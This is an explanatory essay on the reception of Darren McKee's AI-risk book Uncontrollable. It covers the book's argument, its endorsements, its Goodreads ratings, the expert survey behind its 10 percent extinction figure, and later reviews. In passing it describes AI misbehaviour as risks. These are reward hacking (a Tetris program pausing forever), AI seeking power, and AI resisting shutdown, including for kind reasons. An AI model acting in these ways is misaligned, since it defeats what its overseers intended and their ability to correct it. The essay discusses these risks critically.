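# Reception and criticism of Darren McKee's book Uncontrollable

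## What the book argues and who endorsed it at its launch in 2023

*Uncontrollable: The Threat of Artificial Superintelligence and the Race to Save the World* is a nonfiction book by the Canadian policy adviser and podcaster Darren McKee, released in November 2023. It introduces the risks of advanced artificial intelligence to readers with no technical background. McKee argues that AI is becoming more capable very quickly, that people may be unable to align or control the most capable systems, and that this much uncertainty is a reason to act early.

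McKee uses artificial superintelligence (ASI) to mean an AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a human expert. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers or users intend. Control means being able to limit, correct or shut down the system, whatever its goals are. Some writers treat alignment and control as one problem. McKee told the interviewer Spencer Greenberg, in Clearer Thinking's *We can't mitigate AI risks we've never imagined* (2023), that he separated them mostly for ease of communication, because a single chapter on both would have been too long. He described alignment as whether an AI does roughly what we want in the way we want, and control as whether we can stop it if it doesn't.

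The book came out at a good time. OpenAI had released ChatGPT a year earlier, and in May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Many people had just learned that leaders of AI companies thought AI might kill everyone, and they wanted to know why.

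### The author and the gap he wanted to fill

McKee came to the subject from policy work. In a written interview with the book site Writers N Authors, he said he had master's degrees in experimental psychology and public administration, had worked as a policy adviser for more than fifteen years, and had written a chapter on AI and autonomy for a 2021 book about the psychology of the television series *Westworld*. He also hosts *The Reality Check*, a podcast about science and critical thinking. About six weeks before the launch, he joined the board of advisors of AIGS Canada, a nonprofit network for AI governance and safety. The network had endorsed the extinction statement that June, so McKee was aligned with people worried about AI before the book came out.

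When the Canadian local news site Doppler announced the book in *New beginner-friendly book on AI risk and safety*, a reader named Valerie McCormick objected that McKee had no technical background in AI or in any field of science or engineering. She is right about AI, but the rest of her objection is too strong, since McKee's background is in experimental psychology, which is a science. He has to rely heavily on the authority of researchers, most noticeably when he estimates dates and probabilities.

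McKee seems to have published the book himself. The retail listings name no publisher, and Audible's page for the audiobook, which he narrates, lists him as the copyright holder for both the text and the recording. The paperback is dated November 17, and Amazon dates the 356-page Kindle edition November 24. McKee announced the book the next day on the EA Forum, an online forum about effective altruism.

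In *Announcing New Beginner-friendly Book on AI Safety and Risk*, McKee (2023) wrote that there were plenty of posts, podcasts and articles on AI safety, but no current book that dealt only with that subject and assumed no prior exposure to it. He admired earlier books such as Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* and Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, but both came out before ChatGPT. He also warned forum readers that they would find little new in his book and might do better to give it to a relative or a policymaker. In later comments on LessWrong, a sister forum more focused on AI, McKee described his intended reader as someone who would pick up a nonfiction book about AI but has no background in science. He thought this group included many influential people. He reasoned that writing for the scientifically trained would lose these readers, and that plain, lively writing was unlikely to put off scientists.

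### From cookies to superintelligence

The medical podcast SGEM (2026), which had McKee on as a guest, describes the book as an introduction and three parts, covering what is happening, what the problems are, and what anyone can do. The introduction recalls how confidently people dismissed nuclear power and how quickly events proved them wrong. The opening chapter is about intelligence in general, and its main example is the cookie, which no other species has ever baked. McKee argues that a cookie looks trivial, but rearranging matter that way takes a surprising amount of understanding, and the same ability produced cars and computers. He then asks what a mind with somewhat more insight than ours might be able to make. He also compares readers with their younger selves. A four-year-old cannot imagine what she will be capable of at forty, and in that sense, he argues, each adult is a superintelligence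 to the child she was.

McKee next argues that AI capabilities are growing exponentially and that human intuition copes badly with exponential growth. To make readers less sure of their own expectations, he collects failed forecasts. In 1901 one of the Wright brothers thought powered flight was fifty years off. *The Economist*'s guide to the year 2020, on sale in December 2019, contained nothing about a pandemic. These examples are effective, but they are weaker evidence than they seem, because nobody keeps a similar list of the revolutions that experts expected and that never came. They do show that being unable to picture something is a poor reason to rule it out, which is most of what McKee needs at this stage of his argument.

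McKee first describes artificial superintelligence (ASI) as "more intelligent than most of us" and later as an AI that "can complete any intellectual task at an expert human level or above", according to the blogger Peter McCluskey, who quotes the book in his review, Bayesian Investor's *Uncontrollable* (2025). Both descriptions set a low bar by the standards of the field. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* gives the mathematician I. J. Good's definition, a machine that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however ...".

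The difference matters to the argument because people might still be able to stop an AI that is only at expert level in everything. Such an AI would outdo any single person, since nobody is at once a surgeon, a tax lawyer and a chip designer, but that doesn't clearly make it unstoppable. McKee partly addresses this gap in the Greenberg interview by saying that the system acts faster than people can respond and notices things about the world that they have missed. McCluskey had no doubt that McKee meant something that might be powerful enough to destroy the world.

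McKee's timelines are also imprecise. McCluskey reports that McKee predicts ASI in ten years at the start of the book, but later, after giving the expert-level definition, says it may take ten years or thirty. A Goodreads reader understood the prediction as "within two decades". McKee draws on many signals, such as surveys of researchers, the opinions of prominent figures on both sides, and the forecasting site Metaculus, where forecasts in late 2023 put artificial general intelligence (AI that roughly matches humans across the board) at about 2030 or earlier. He told Greenberg that everyone is "kind of guessing", though some guesses are better than others. He gives timelines and risk separate chapters because a person can expect very capable AI soon and still expect it to be harmless, and two people can't make progress in an argument until they know which of the two they disagree about.

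### Why alignment and control might fail

McKee spends two chapters on alignment. The easier one uses Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics to argue that simple rules fail in real cases. Under these science-fiction rules, a robot must not harm people, must obey them, and must protect itself, in that order of priority. In one example, which McCluskey quotes, McKee asks whether a robot that must not injure people could cut into a patient to remove a tumor.

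The other chapter covers ways an AI can satisfy the letter of its instructions. In the Greenberg interview, McKee cited a program that was told to avoid losing at Tetris and paused the game forever. He thinks people already know this behavior from home, where a host short of time before a dinner party shoves the mess into a closet so the room looks clean. AI researchers call it "reward hacking" when a system gets the score without doing the job the score was supposed to measure.

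McKee describes a second alignment problem, which is deciding whose wishes an AI should follow. Four people ordering a pizza will disagree about the toppings and then about the restaurant, and he asks what happens when the disagreement is about ethics. A company could solve the technical problem perfectly and still build an AI that serves only the company. McKee remarks that nobody elected the heads of the AI labs to settle the question. He says harm could come from accidents, misuse by bad actors, and AI systems that seek power for themselves.

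McKee's main analogy for control is the smartphone. People choose their phones and feel that they own them, but would find it very hard or practically impossible to live without one, use one without accepting the user agreements, or keep it off the internet. He expects AI to follow the same path, with people adopting it because they like it and then finding that the world has been reorganized around it. That is also his answer to the suggestion that we could just switch off a dangerous AI. The internet has no off switch either, and countries would struggle to agree on when to use one.

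Greenberg pointed out a weakness in this comparison, which is that the internet doesn't *try* to stay on, whereas a capable agent with its own goals might work to prevent its shutdown. McKee agreed and said his analogies are stepping stones. But they illustrate only one kind of lost control, in which people become too dependent on a system to stop using it. Extinction seems to require the other kind, in which the system actively resists, and the phone analogy gives readers very little sense of what that would be like.

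### Acting without knowing

McKee told Greenberg that the parts of the problem have to occur together: if people could align AI, they would worry less about controlling it, and if progress were slow, they would have time to work on both. A skeptic could object that a conclusion with several conditions is less probable than any one of them. McKee replies that the probability doesn't have to be high. The Carleton University student newspaper The Charlatan reports that he puts the chance of human extinction at 10 percent if the world ignores experts' risk assessments, and a Goodreads reviewer recalls him asking whether you would use a phone with a 10 percent chance of blowing your head off.

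McKee also argues that nobody can be neutral about AI, because people who do nothing have in practice sided with those who say nothing needs doing. Greenberg objected that attention is limited and that everyone has to leave most problems alone, and McKee granted it. McKee's better argument is that societies often need ten or twenty years to organize against a threat, so even a reader who expects ASI in twenty years has reason to start now. This argument holds up well if the dates are wrong, but less well if the 10 percent figure is wrong, and readers depend on expert opinion for that figure.

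### The proposals

McKee wants a moonshot, in McCluskey's account of the book, to "develop safe, advanced AI in this decade". The measures under that banner are more ordinary. In his launch interviews McKee called for:

- heavy investment in AI safety research
- audits and evaluations of powerful models, and licenses for their developers
- legal liability for the harm that models cause
- more transparency and tighter security at AI companies
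- tracking of advanced chips, so that governments know who could train a frontier model

McCluskey also mentions mandatory labels on AI-generated content. The Goodreads reviewer Zarathustra Goertzel mentions possible certificates for running models on powerful hardware, and says McKee cites the international bans on human cloning as a precedent for cooperation.

Greenberg asked how regulators would notice a sudden jump in a model's ability. McKee suggested that companies should have to pass safety checks before training a model as well as before releasing it, and should write down in advance what they expect it to be able to do. A company would earn some trust if its predictions kept coming true, and would get less freedom to build the next model if it kept being surprised. But the first bad surprise might already cause serious harm.

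Companies would keep building AI under these rules. McKee calls the goal "safe AI innovation", though Goertzel suspected he would ban research on human-level AI if nobody could guarantee its safety. McKee also advises individual readers to learn about the issue, talk to friends, donate, volunteer, and above all press elected representatives. In a passage from page 15 that he posted on LessWrong, he warns that if readers stay out of it, the small groups now steering AI "will decide your future for you".

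### The endorsements and the best-seller label

The front cover quotes Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, according to London Futurists' *What is your p(doom)?*, which introduces an interview with McKee. Tegmark praised the book as "captivating, balanced and remarkably up-to-date" and called its subject the most important issue of our time. William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher who helped found effective altruism, called it the "most accessible and engaging introduction" to AI risk he had read. Duncan Cass-Beggs, who directs an initiative on global AI risk at a Canadian think tank, recommended it to policymakers. McKee's launch post also names Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, among those who gave blurbs, but Amazon's page quotes only the other three.

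All four already took AI risk seriously. Tegmark had written *Life 3.0*, which McKee used as a source and copied in ending chapters with key messages. Tegmark also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which had called in March 2023 for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. McKee appeared on the institute's podcast a week after the launch, in *Darren McKee on Uncontrollable Superintelligence* (2023). MacAskill had treated advanced AI as a major long-term danger in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). Yampolskiy went further than McKee, who says only that we may not be able to control AI safely. In his own book, which was then forthcoming and also had "Uncontrollable" in its title, Yampolskiy reports finding no evidence that anyone can, according to a summary by the Lifeboat Foundation.

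Authors choose whom to ask for a blurb and which words to print, so blurbs are a poor guide to what most readers will think. These still carry some information, because Tegmark was well placed to say whether the book was current and MacAskill has presumably read many introductions to AI risk. But the man who called the book "accessible" was judging on behalf of beginners without being one himself, and "balanced" would have meant more from someone who thought the danger was exaggerated.

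The promotional text on Amazon and Audible opens with "#1 BEST SELLER AMAZON.ca", which is even weaker evidence because it gives no category or date. Amazon ranks books in many narrow categories as well as overall and updates the ranks often, so the book probably led one such category on the Canadian site for a time around its launch. By May 2024, the Kindle edition ranked 823,678th in the US Kindle Store and 62nd in "Safety & Health Engineering". These ranks are from a different country six months after the launch, so they don't refute the label, but they don't suggest a large general readership either. The label has since spread to McKee's media profile on Qwoted, a service that connects journalists with experts, which calls him a "best-selling author".

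### The title and the cover

Some likely supporters of the book found its title and cover a little excessive. On November 27, two days after announcing the book, McKee told a commenter on the EA Forum that a title and cover have to be intriguing and immediately understandable, and that what draws some readers will put off others. He said he could have added a question mark or picked a calmer image, but that safety researchers and the heads of the leading AI companies believed the product they were developing could lead to extinction, and "this is an alarming fact about the world". He added that the book's text "is more nuanced and cautious".

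He also told Greenberg that the word *threat* in the subtitle leaves open how likely the danger is. He had deliberately kept robot heads and glowing eyes off the cover. The defense works for the tone, since a reader who learns what those executives had signed has good reason to be alarmed. It works less well for the word "Uncontrollable," which is a flat claim about what superintelligence will be like, because McKee argues throughout the 350-page book that nobody knows what it will be like.

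## Readers' reviews and the book's use as an introduction, from late 2023

Readers began posting reviews on the book-rating site Goodreads before McKee had announced *Uncontrollable* on the EA Forum. Four reviews appeared between November 22 and 24, 2023, and six more by the end of the year. All ten are favorable. Of the six people who posted in November, five had reviewed only one or two books on the site by April 2025. Some of them probably knew McKee or had mutual acquaintances with him, and wanted to help. That's normal for a book without a publisher's marketing, but it makes the early praise weak evidence of the book's quality.

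### Sixty ratings

Goodreads showed 52 ratings in late April 2025. By July 2025, the latest count available, Goodreads had 60.

| Stars | April 2025 | July 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30 | 32 | +2 |
| 4 | 11 | 13 | +2 |
| 3 | 7 | 11 | +4 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 4.27 | 4.20 | −0.07 |

The 52 ratings in April add up to 222 stars, an average of 4.27. The July ratings add up to 252 stars, an average of 4.2. So the eight additional ratings contributed 30 stars, an average of 3.75, about half a star below the earlier readers' average.

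Eight ratings are too few to establish that later readers liked the book less. If two of the four new three-star readers had given five stars, the eight would have averaged 4.25 and the difference would have vanished. A decline would still make sense, since friends and allies usually read a book first, and the first real complaint in the written reviews dates from February 2024. Even all sixty ratings are little guide to readers in general, since they come from people who chose to read a book on this subject and then to rate it. The only Goodreads lists that included the book in July 2025 were two lists of books on effective altruism.

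Few reviewers disclose a tie to McKee. On Goodreads, a reviewer named Adam calls McKee a friend whose conversation shaped his own views on AI, and an undergraduate named Gatlen, who hopes to work in AI safety, says McKee gave him the audiobook. Audible's US and UK pages each mark one review as from a listener who got the audiobook free. On the Canadian page, a listener describes McKee as a mentor and the most brilliant person they know. That makes five disclosures, though Gatlen may also have written the marked review on the US page. Undisclosed ties could easily be more common than disclosed ones.

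Two of the Goodreads reviews also appear on Audible and two more on Amazon, so adding up the praise from all three sites would count some people twice. The reviews on a 2024 copy of Amazon's US page are all positive. The closest to a complaint is from a reader in Canada, who found the viewpoint "very Western" but the argument convincing. Amazon puts selected "top reviews" first, so harsher ones may have been further down.

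### Praise on behalf of beginners

Reviewers agree most about the book's clarity, calling it easy, quick and well organized, and many praise the analogies. A Goodreads reviewer named Jordan put it above three of the standard books on the subject, Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem* and Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Several people liked that McKee ends with policies and steps for ordinary citizens. The narration got a more mixed response. One Canadian listener found McKee "a little robotic" at normal speed and recommended playing the audiobook at 1.2x.

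Many of these people were not beginners, though. Adam had worried about AI safety for about a decade. Another Goodreads reader recommended the book to fellow "armchair experts", and more strongly as a gift for someone who should be worrying more. Two of the American Audible reviewers said they already knew a lot about the field. Readers like these can judge whether McKee left out anything important, but they can only guess how a newcomer will find the book.

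Fewer of the readers seem to have been new to the argument, and they were less enthusiastic. One American listener lost interest when McKee began explaining how neural networks work, gave up after about two hours, and called the book's description "False marketing". Olivia, on Goodreads in April 2025, wrote that the book was only about a risk as high as that of nuclear weapons, and that we don't know how the harm would come about or how to stop it fully. A reader called inka, writing the same month, thought McKee's attempts to stir emotion often hurt his credibility, but still understood the case for extinction risk a bit better and was more open to it after reading the book, as McKee had hoped.

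Olivia's complaint matters because a threat that nobody can describe is hard to take seriously. McKee and Spencer Greenberg discussed the problem on Clearer Thinking. A detailed story about how AI causes a catastrophe is almost certainly wrong in its details, so critics can easily find fault with it, but without a story people have nothing concrete to picture. McKee responded with an analogy: he would certainly lose to the best chess program, though he couldn't say which moves would beat him. This is a good reply to someone who demands exact details, but it doesn't help someone who doubts that AI and humanity are in a contest at all. McKee admitted that the analogy doesn't satisfy everyone.

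### The exploding phone

Zarathustra Goertzel made the fullest case that the book is alarmist, in a Goodreads review of February 2024. He thinks the book is well written and McKee well-intentioned, but he wants people to develop beneficial human-level AI while managing its risks, and doubts that a focus on extinction helps with that. He calls the tone "very polarizing" because McKee leaves no room for neutrality. He finds the comparison with a phone that has a 10 percent chance of blowing your head off off-base, and therefore "mainly unpleasant emotional needling". He recommends Mustafa Suleyman's *The Coming Wave* and Russell's *Human Compatible* for balance. Since Russell takes the possibility of human extinction very seriously, Goertzel must object partly to how McKee tries to persuade readers.

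The phone comparison was also inka's example of what damaged the book's credibility, and it's easy to see why. A reader who thinks the risk from AI is one in a million learns nothing from hearing that one in ten would be intolerable. The comparison also makes refusal look far too easy. Someone can turn down a lethal phone and buy a different one without anyone else having to do anything, but turning down advanced AI would mean giving up whatever medicine and wealth it might bring, and it would only work if everyone else turned it down too.

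McKee has a better defense against the broader charge of one-sidedness. He told Greenberg that it's reasonable to be sympathetic to most positions on AI, given how uncertain everything is, and that he wanted people to ask whether they would rather be overprepared or underprepared. In *Artificial intelligence is evolving; we aren't keeping up*, an interview in the student newspaper The Queen's Journal, he said that people will and should use AI, and compared it to a calculator, which children shouldn't lean on too early but adults would be foolish to do without. Jordan found the book "sober" despite its cover, though a reader can accept all of this and still find the phone manipulative.

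### Where the 10 percent comes from

The student paper The Charlatan found the 10 percent figure in the chapter "Artificial Superintelligence Is A Risk To Humanity", where McKee ties it to AI experts' risk assessments. He told Greenberg that one signal he used was a survey by Katja Grace, the lead researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. The number probably comes from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the edition available while he was writing.

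AI Impacts contacted about 4,271 people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and 738 of them (17 percent) answered at least in part. It asked participants to imagine that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100 percentage points among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The median for the worst outcome, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", was 5 percent. The mean was 14 percent, because some people gave very high numbers. A quarter of respondents gave it zero, and 48 percent gave it 10 percent or more.

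AI Impacts then asked a subset of the participants one of two more specific questions. Some estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and their median answer was 5 percent. Others estimated the probability that humans would be unable to control advanced AI and that this would cause the same result, and their median answer was 10 percent.

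These two answers are inconsistent, because losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction and can't be more likely than all the ways combined. AI Impacts points out that different random groups answered the two questions, so the gap could be noise. It could also come from the representativeness heuristic, in which a more specific story feels more probable than a vague one. A writer who wanted one number from this survey could have chosen 5 as easily as 10.

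Both questions also cover more than extinction, and neither has a deadline. A future in which people survive but permanently lose their say over the world would count, whereas the phone in McKee's analogy kills its owner.

Some researchers think such questions are not worth asking. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey's next edition, in 2023, and regretted it. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objects that the survey focuses on "baseless speculation about human extinction" without specifying a mechanism, and that this distracts from urgent existing problems. Grace replied that at least one survey should measure whether AI researchers consider existential risk a concern. AI Impacts' *FAQ* adds that assigning different wordings at random tests whether the wording affects the answers, and that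 in 2023 all three versions of the extinction question produced medians of 5 or 10 percent.

That is decent evidence that many AI researchers, when asked, don't dismiss the danger. It is much weaker evidence about the size of the danger, because nobody has a track record of predicting human extinction and the respondents didn't have to explain their numbers. It may be enough for McKee's argument, which doesn't depend on the 10 percent figure. He told Greenberg that even a 1 to 5 percent chance of great harm should affect how people prepare.

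Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) made a very similar comparison almost three years after McKee. According to the article, a 10 percent chance of doom can be shorthand inside an AI lab for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent, while in ordinary life almost nobody would accept such odds from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. This suggests a better analogy than the phone. People expect a manufacturer to show that an aircraft is safe before they board it, and "we're very uncertain" would ground the plane. The comparison is then about who has the burden of proof, and it still holds if the true risk turns out to be 2 percent.

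### How much McKee simplified

A Goodreads reader who liked the book wrote in November 2024 that McKee's reasoning "tends to rely more on expert judgement than first-principles reasoning". The reader thought this an understandable trade-off for accessibility, but found the first few chapters slow and chapters 8 and 9 very dense. The Charlatan's reviewer took nearly the opposite view of the difficulty, finding the explanations professional and not oversimplified, but thought the book needlessly repetitive at times, partly because every chapter ends with "key messages". Other readers liked those summaries.

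The two judgments are compatible. McKee explains how AI works in so much detail that the American listener gave up. He gives much less detail on whether AI will kill us, and asks readers to trust people who have thought about it longer. That question needs the detail more, because a reader can follow the argument for extinction risk without knowing what a neural network is, but can't evaluate it without some account of why a misaligned AI would go as far as killing everyone.

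McKee told Greenberg that he tried to imagine what each word would mean to someone new to the subject, and that he had acquaintances outside the field look at the text. The book does not use the term "orthogonality thesis" (the claim that an AI can be very intelligent and have almost any goal), and McKee explains probability through the weather forecast.

The Charlatan's review offers a little evidence of whether the book's ideas got across. The reviewer quotes McKee's statement that superintelligence "will likely be our final invention" and can't tell whether he means our greatest invention or the end of us. The phrase goes back to I. J. Good, who meant that once a machine is better than people at inventing things, people no longer need to invent anything. This is why progress might be expected to speed up after AI reaches human level, so it's a serious point to miss. The reviewer also seems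 to think that AI improves so fast because artificial networks mimic the brain. One student's confusion doesn't prove that the book confuses people, but this student was an educated newcomer who read carefully enough to write a review and found everything admirably clear.

### The missing call for a halt

In a December 2023 EA Forum post, *Giving away copies of Uncontrollable by Darren McKee*, Greg Colbourn (2023) called the book the "Best introduction to AI risk for 2023/4" but complained that McKee, after going through many policy options, "stops short of saying we need to shut it all down". Colbourn wanted a global moratorium on artificial general intelligence because he thought time was running out for the alignment breakthroughs that would make it safe. He allowed that some of McKee's measures, such as legal liability and mandatory evaluations, could amount to a moratorium if governments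 applied them fully.

McKee answered the same point in a comment on LessWrong. He had thought it better "strategically" to argue for a desirable goal, safe AI innovation, than for the negative one of stopping everything. He added that sufficiently strong safety requirements might slow or restrict development anyway. This is a sensible way to keep a general reader's attention, but it makes the book an unreliable guide to how far McKee would go if AI couldn't be made safe. It was therefore not unreasonable for Goertzel to suspect that he wanted a ban.

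Colbourn also found the ending a bit disappointing, though he blamed this more on the situation than on the author, which seems fair. By his account, McKee's reasons for hope are that the future is uncertain and that despair makes people less useful. McKee gave Greenberg a slightly fuller version, saying that an unsolved problem may still be solvable and that people are more likely to find an answer if they look for one. He said that even a 10 percent chance of success would be worth trying for.

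### Free copies, podcasts and a reading list

Despite his reservations, Colbourn offered to buy the book for anyone who wanted it. At first people sent him an address and he ordered a copy from Amazon. By early January 2024 he had partnered with Impact Books, which took the orders and sent the book out free. He encouraged people to pass their copies on, and offered to fund local groups that wanted to distribute more. He didn't say how many copies he gave away.

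Forum user yanni, who organizes people around AI safety in Australia, asked under Colbourn's post who should receive the books, and had ChatGPT suggest colleagues in tech, family, community leaders and students. He had already asked under McKee's launch post about a discount for bulk orders, and McKee invited him to get in touch. Neither thread mentions a course or reading group that adopted the book. Giveaways like this reach people through someone who already cares about AI risk. McKee meant the book to spread that way, but giveaways won't get it far beyond friends of the community.

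Podcasts did more to introduce McKee to new audiences. After interviews with the Future of Life Institute and Clearer Thinking in December 2023, he gave his odds of catastrophe and said when he expected superintelligence on London Futurists in January 2024. In May, Coleman Snell, the host of *On What Matters*, interviewed him for nearly an hour and a half (Snell, 2024, *Superintelligence, AI, and Extinction with Darren McKee*). These audiences had mostly chosen shows about the future or about ideas.

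No major newspaper or academic journal appears to have reviewed the book, and the Charlatan's is the only newspaper review to have surfaced. The Queen's Journal interviewed McKee as an alumnus of its university, and the Ontario site Doppler announced the publication. McKee attributes the book's limited reach to his not being famous and having no existing following or institution behind him. He says that people who do read it "seem to really like it". Most do, though by July 2025 a quarter of its Goodreads raters had given it three stars or fewer.

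The book had a more lasting place on the reading list of AISafety.info, a website that explains AI safety to newcomers. An earlier version of the list began with *Uncontrollable*, calling it the "latest layman's introduction" to existential risk from AI, and placed it ahead of Russell's and Christian's books. After *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out in September 2025, the website revised the list, *What are some good books about AI safety?*, to put the new book first and call it the "latest". *Uncontrollable* moved to second, still ahead of the older introductions, and its description was otherwise almost unchanged. Both versions start with the newest introduction, so the change doesn't imply that the editors thought less of McKee's book. They described the new book more narrowly, as an introduction to AI safety "as MIRI sees it".

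## Closer criticism in 2025 and the comparison with If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

Peter McCluskey published the most careful review of *Uncontrollable* on his blog, Bayesian Investor, in January 2025, fourteen months after the book came out. He called it "by far the best introduction to AI risk" for newcomers, though he already knew nearly everything in it and so was guessing how beginners would take it. He found no passage that had clearly gone out of date, which he thought unusual for an AI book of that age, and the book made him re-examine questions he had neglected for years.

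The rest of McCluskey's review is complaints, mostly that McKee is overconfident. McCluskey estimated that the faults made the book perhaps 10 percent less valuable than a hypothetical ideal book, which he said he wasn't wise enough to write. That seems about right if the book is meant to get newcomers to take AI risk seriously, but one of his objections should lower its value much more if it is meant to explain why AI might kill everyone.

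### Asimov's laws and the surgeon

McCluskey first criticizes McKee's shifting definitions of ASI and shifting estimates of when it will arrive. He partly excuses the estimates, which vary between ten and thirty years, because they fairly reflect how uncertain experts are. The shifting definitions are harder to excuse, because a reader who accepts that expert-level AI is ten years away still needs a reason to expect AI that could destroy the world.

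McCluskey spends much longer on Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which McKee says "are not even remotely viable". He responds to McKee's worry about the robot surgeon by saying that current AIs have enough common sense to handle such a case. Five years earlier, he had worried that programmers would have to install such laws before AIs were smart enough to understand them. He estimates that AIs instead came to understand the laws better than 90 percent of humans can while developers could still at least partly change the AIs' goals.

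McCluskey is right about the surgeon example, which was weak even in 2023, when ChatGPT could have explained why an operation is not an assault. But McKee's wider point holds, because an AI that handles surgery sensibly does so by drawing on a great deal it has learned about what people mean by harm, and very little on the wording of Asimov's law. An AI could also understand a law without following it, as McCluskey grants. He says an order to obey the Three Laws has to compete with other pressures on an AI's goals, and he isn't sure that AI companies will care enough to resolve the conflicts. McKee doesn't discuss this problem, which would remain even if AIs understood us perfectly.

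McCluskey has a better argument against Asimov's laws than the surgeon example. The First Law also forbids a robot to let people come to harm through inaction. An AI that took this literally would move most of the world's resources out of things like beer, skiing and fancy churches and into curing cancer and depression. McCluskey got Anthropic's chatbot Claude to agree that well over 90 percent of rich countries' GDP would go to reducing harm, though he wondered whether its answer was just what he wanted to hear. The argument doesn't depend on Claude's answer. McCluskey would put obedience first, but Asimov puts it second, so AIs would follow people's orders only after running out of avoidable harm to prevent, which might take millennia.

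This helps McKee more than McCluskey acknowledges. A robot that follows the First Law has to resist being switched off if that would leave a patient uncured. McKee could have used that case to show beginners an AI that resists shutdown for kind reasons, which he can't do with his smartphone comparison.

### The missing step to extinction

In one short paragraph, McCluskey makes his most damaging objection, that McKee "doesn't quite explain how misalignment implies extinction". Based on McKee's analysis alone, McCluskey would expect a future like the film *WALL-E*, where people live safe but mediocre lives, and would be confused about why so many experts talk about extinction. He excuses McKee because the topic is tricky and few upcoming decisions depend on whether AIs treat us like pets or the way humans treated Neanderthals.

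He forgives the book too quickly. Elsewhere in the review he notes that someone who expects to die in a few years may highly value even a 1 percent chance that AI adds centuries to human life. Such a person could reasonably risk a dull future for everyone but not everyone's death. Voters deciding how much innovation to give up face the same choice. The 10 percent figure that readers remember from the book is also a chance of *extinction*, and readers who can't explain how misalignment would cause extinction have to take the figure on trust.

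The missing step is hard for experts too. Even people who expect a misaligned ASI to take over disagree about whether it would kill everyone in the process. A beginner's book could have set out that disagreement in a few pages.

McCluskey was happier with McKee's account of why people will hand over control. McKee argues that AI will be addictive, that consumers already leave control of their phones to the companies that make them, and that an army that waits for human decisions will be too slow to match a rival that has automated them. McCluskey thought these arguments fell short of proof but were more than enough to create a presumption of danger.

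### A moonshot without rocket scientists

McKee's "moonshot" reminded McCluskey more of the Department of Homeland Security than of NASA in the 1960s. He described the policies as "ways to make people think 10% more carefully" before mostly carrying on as they were. He was least impressed by labels on AI content, because they would catch amateur deepfakes but a professional disinformation agency would ignore the law. He thought that stronger liability was one of the safer ideas, but that if it slowed American companies a lot, the most powerful AIs might come from countries with weaker legal systems. He thought public funding for alignment research was the policy closest to the moonshot's stated aim.

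Whether McKee's proposals are modest depends on how they are enforced. Licenses and evaluations could restrict companies severely if regulators set a high bar, as both Greg Colbourn and McKee had noticed. McCluskey's other criticism is stronger. The Apollo program used rocket scientists with proven expertise, while alignment has many people who think they are experts and nothing close to agreement about whose ideas are promising. McKee doesn't say how a government should choose among them, which is a serious gap in a book that relies on experts for its dates and odds.

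McKee's proposal to trust AI companies more when their predictions about new models come true was part of an answer. A public funder could judge alignment researchers the same way, but only by their predictions about AIs that are still too weak to be dangerous. McCluskey wished he could call the policy section a serious flaw, but it was closer than he liked to an accurate portrayal of the leading safety plans.

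By the end of the review, McCluskey had lowered his probability of human extinction this century from 15 percent to 12 percent, still slightly above the figure that one Goodreads reviewer had found so unpleasant. He had also raised his probability of a safe but disappointing future to 10 percent. The book is a warning, but he credits it with making him rethink alignment in light of recent evidence about how AIs work, so McKee's examples may have reassured him because they no longer seemed frightening. The three-point drop is small, and McCluskey warned that nobody knows enough to be confident about any of this.

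### "Did you read my book?"

In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Both are at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence. They argue that ASI built with anything like current techniques would kill everyone on Earth, and that governments must therefore stop anyone from building it.

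Buck Shlegeris recommended *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to lay readers in *I enjoyed most of IABIED* (2025), published a day after the book came out. Shlegeris is an AI safety researcher who once worked with Yudkowsky and Soares and now disagrees with them about a lot. He thought the last part of the book ranged from okay to awful, but he knew of no other resource for laypeople "half as good" at explaining what AI is and making the basic case for misalignment risk. He called it "a shocking oversight" that nobody had written such a book earlier.

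McKee asked in the comments whether Shlegeris had read *Uncontrollable*. Shlegeris hadn't, though he had seen copies around. He said McKee might be totally right, apologized if so, and asked for a digital copy without promising to finish it. His "half as good" remark is therefore no evidence of the book's quality, but it shows how little attention the book had received among the people best placed to recommend it.

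McKee posted his own review the next day. He declared a possible conflict of interest and said he had badly wanted the new book to replace his as the one to give a curious layperson, but he concluded that *Uncontrollable* was still the better introduction. He would normally have considered it poor form to say so, but many of the people he hopes to reach read only a couple of nonfiction books a year and are unlikely to read two about AI. His openness was to his credit, but he was still judging the MIRI book by the standards he had designed his own book to meet.

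### Aliens or pizza

McKee's main complaint was that the MIRI book is too short for such an extreme claim, and he wanted it to be at least 20 percent longer. He thought its chapters stopped just as they got going. Much of the argument is on a website that readers reach through QR codes, which he expected most people to ignore, especially audiobook listeners. The MIRI audiobook runs a little over six hours, compared with over ten for his own.

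One commenter guessed that a book 20 percent longer would have 20 percent fewer readers, and that the added material would convince about another 5 percent of readers. The commenter concluded that the extra pages weren't worth it, but that depends on how persuasive the short book is. If the short book reaches 100 people and convinces 30, the longer one reaches 80 and convinces 35 percent of them, or 28. If the short book convinces only 10 of its 100 readers, the longer one convinces 12. The two versions tie when the short book convinces 20 percent of its readers, which is a high rate for a book arguing that everyone will die.

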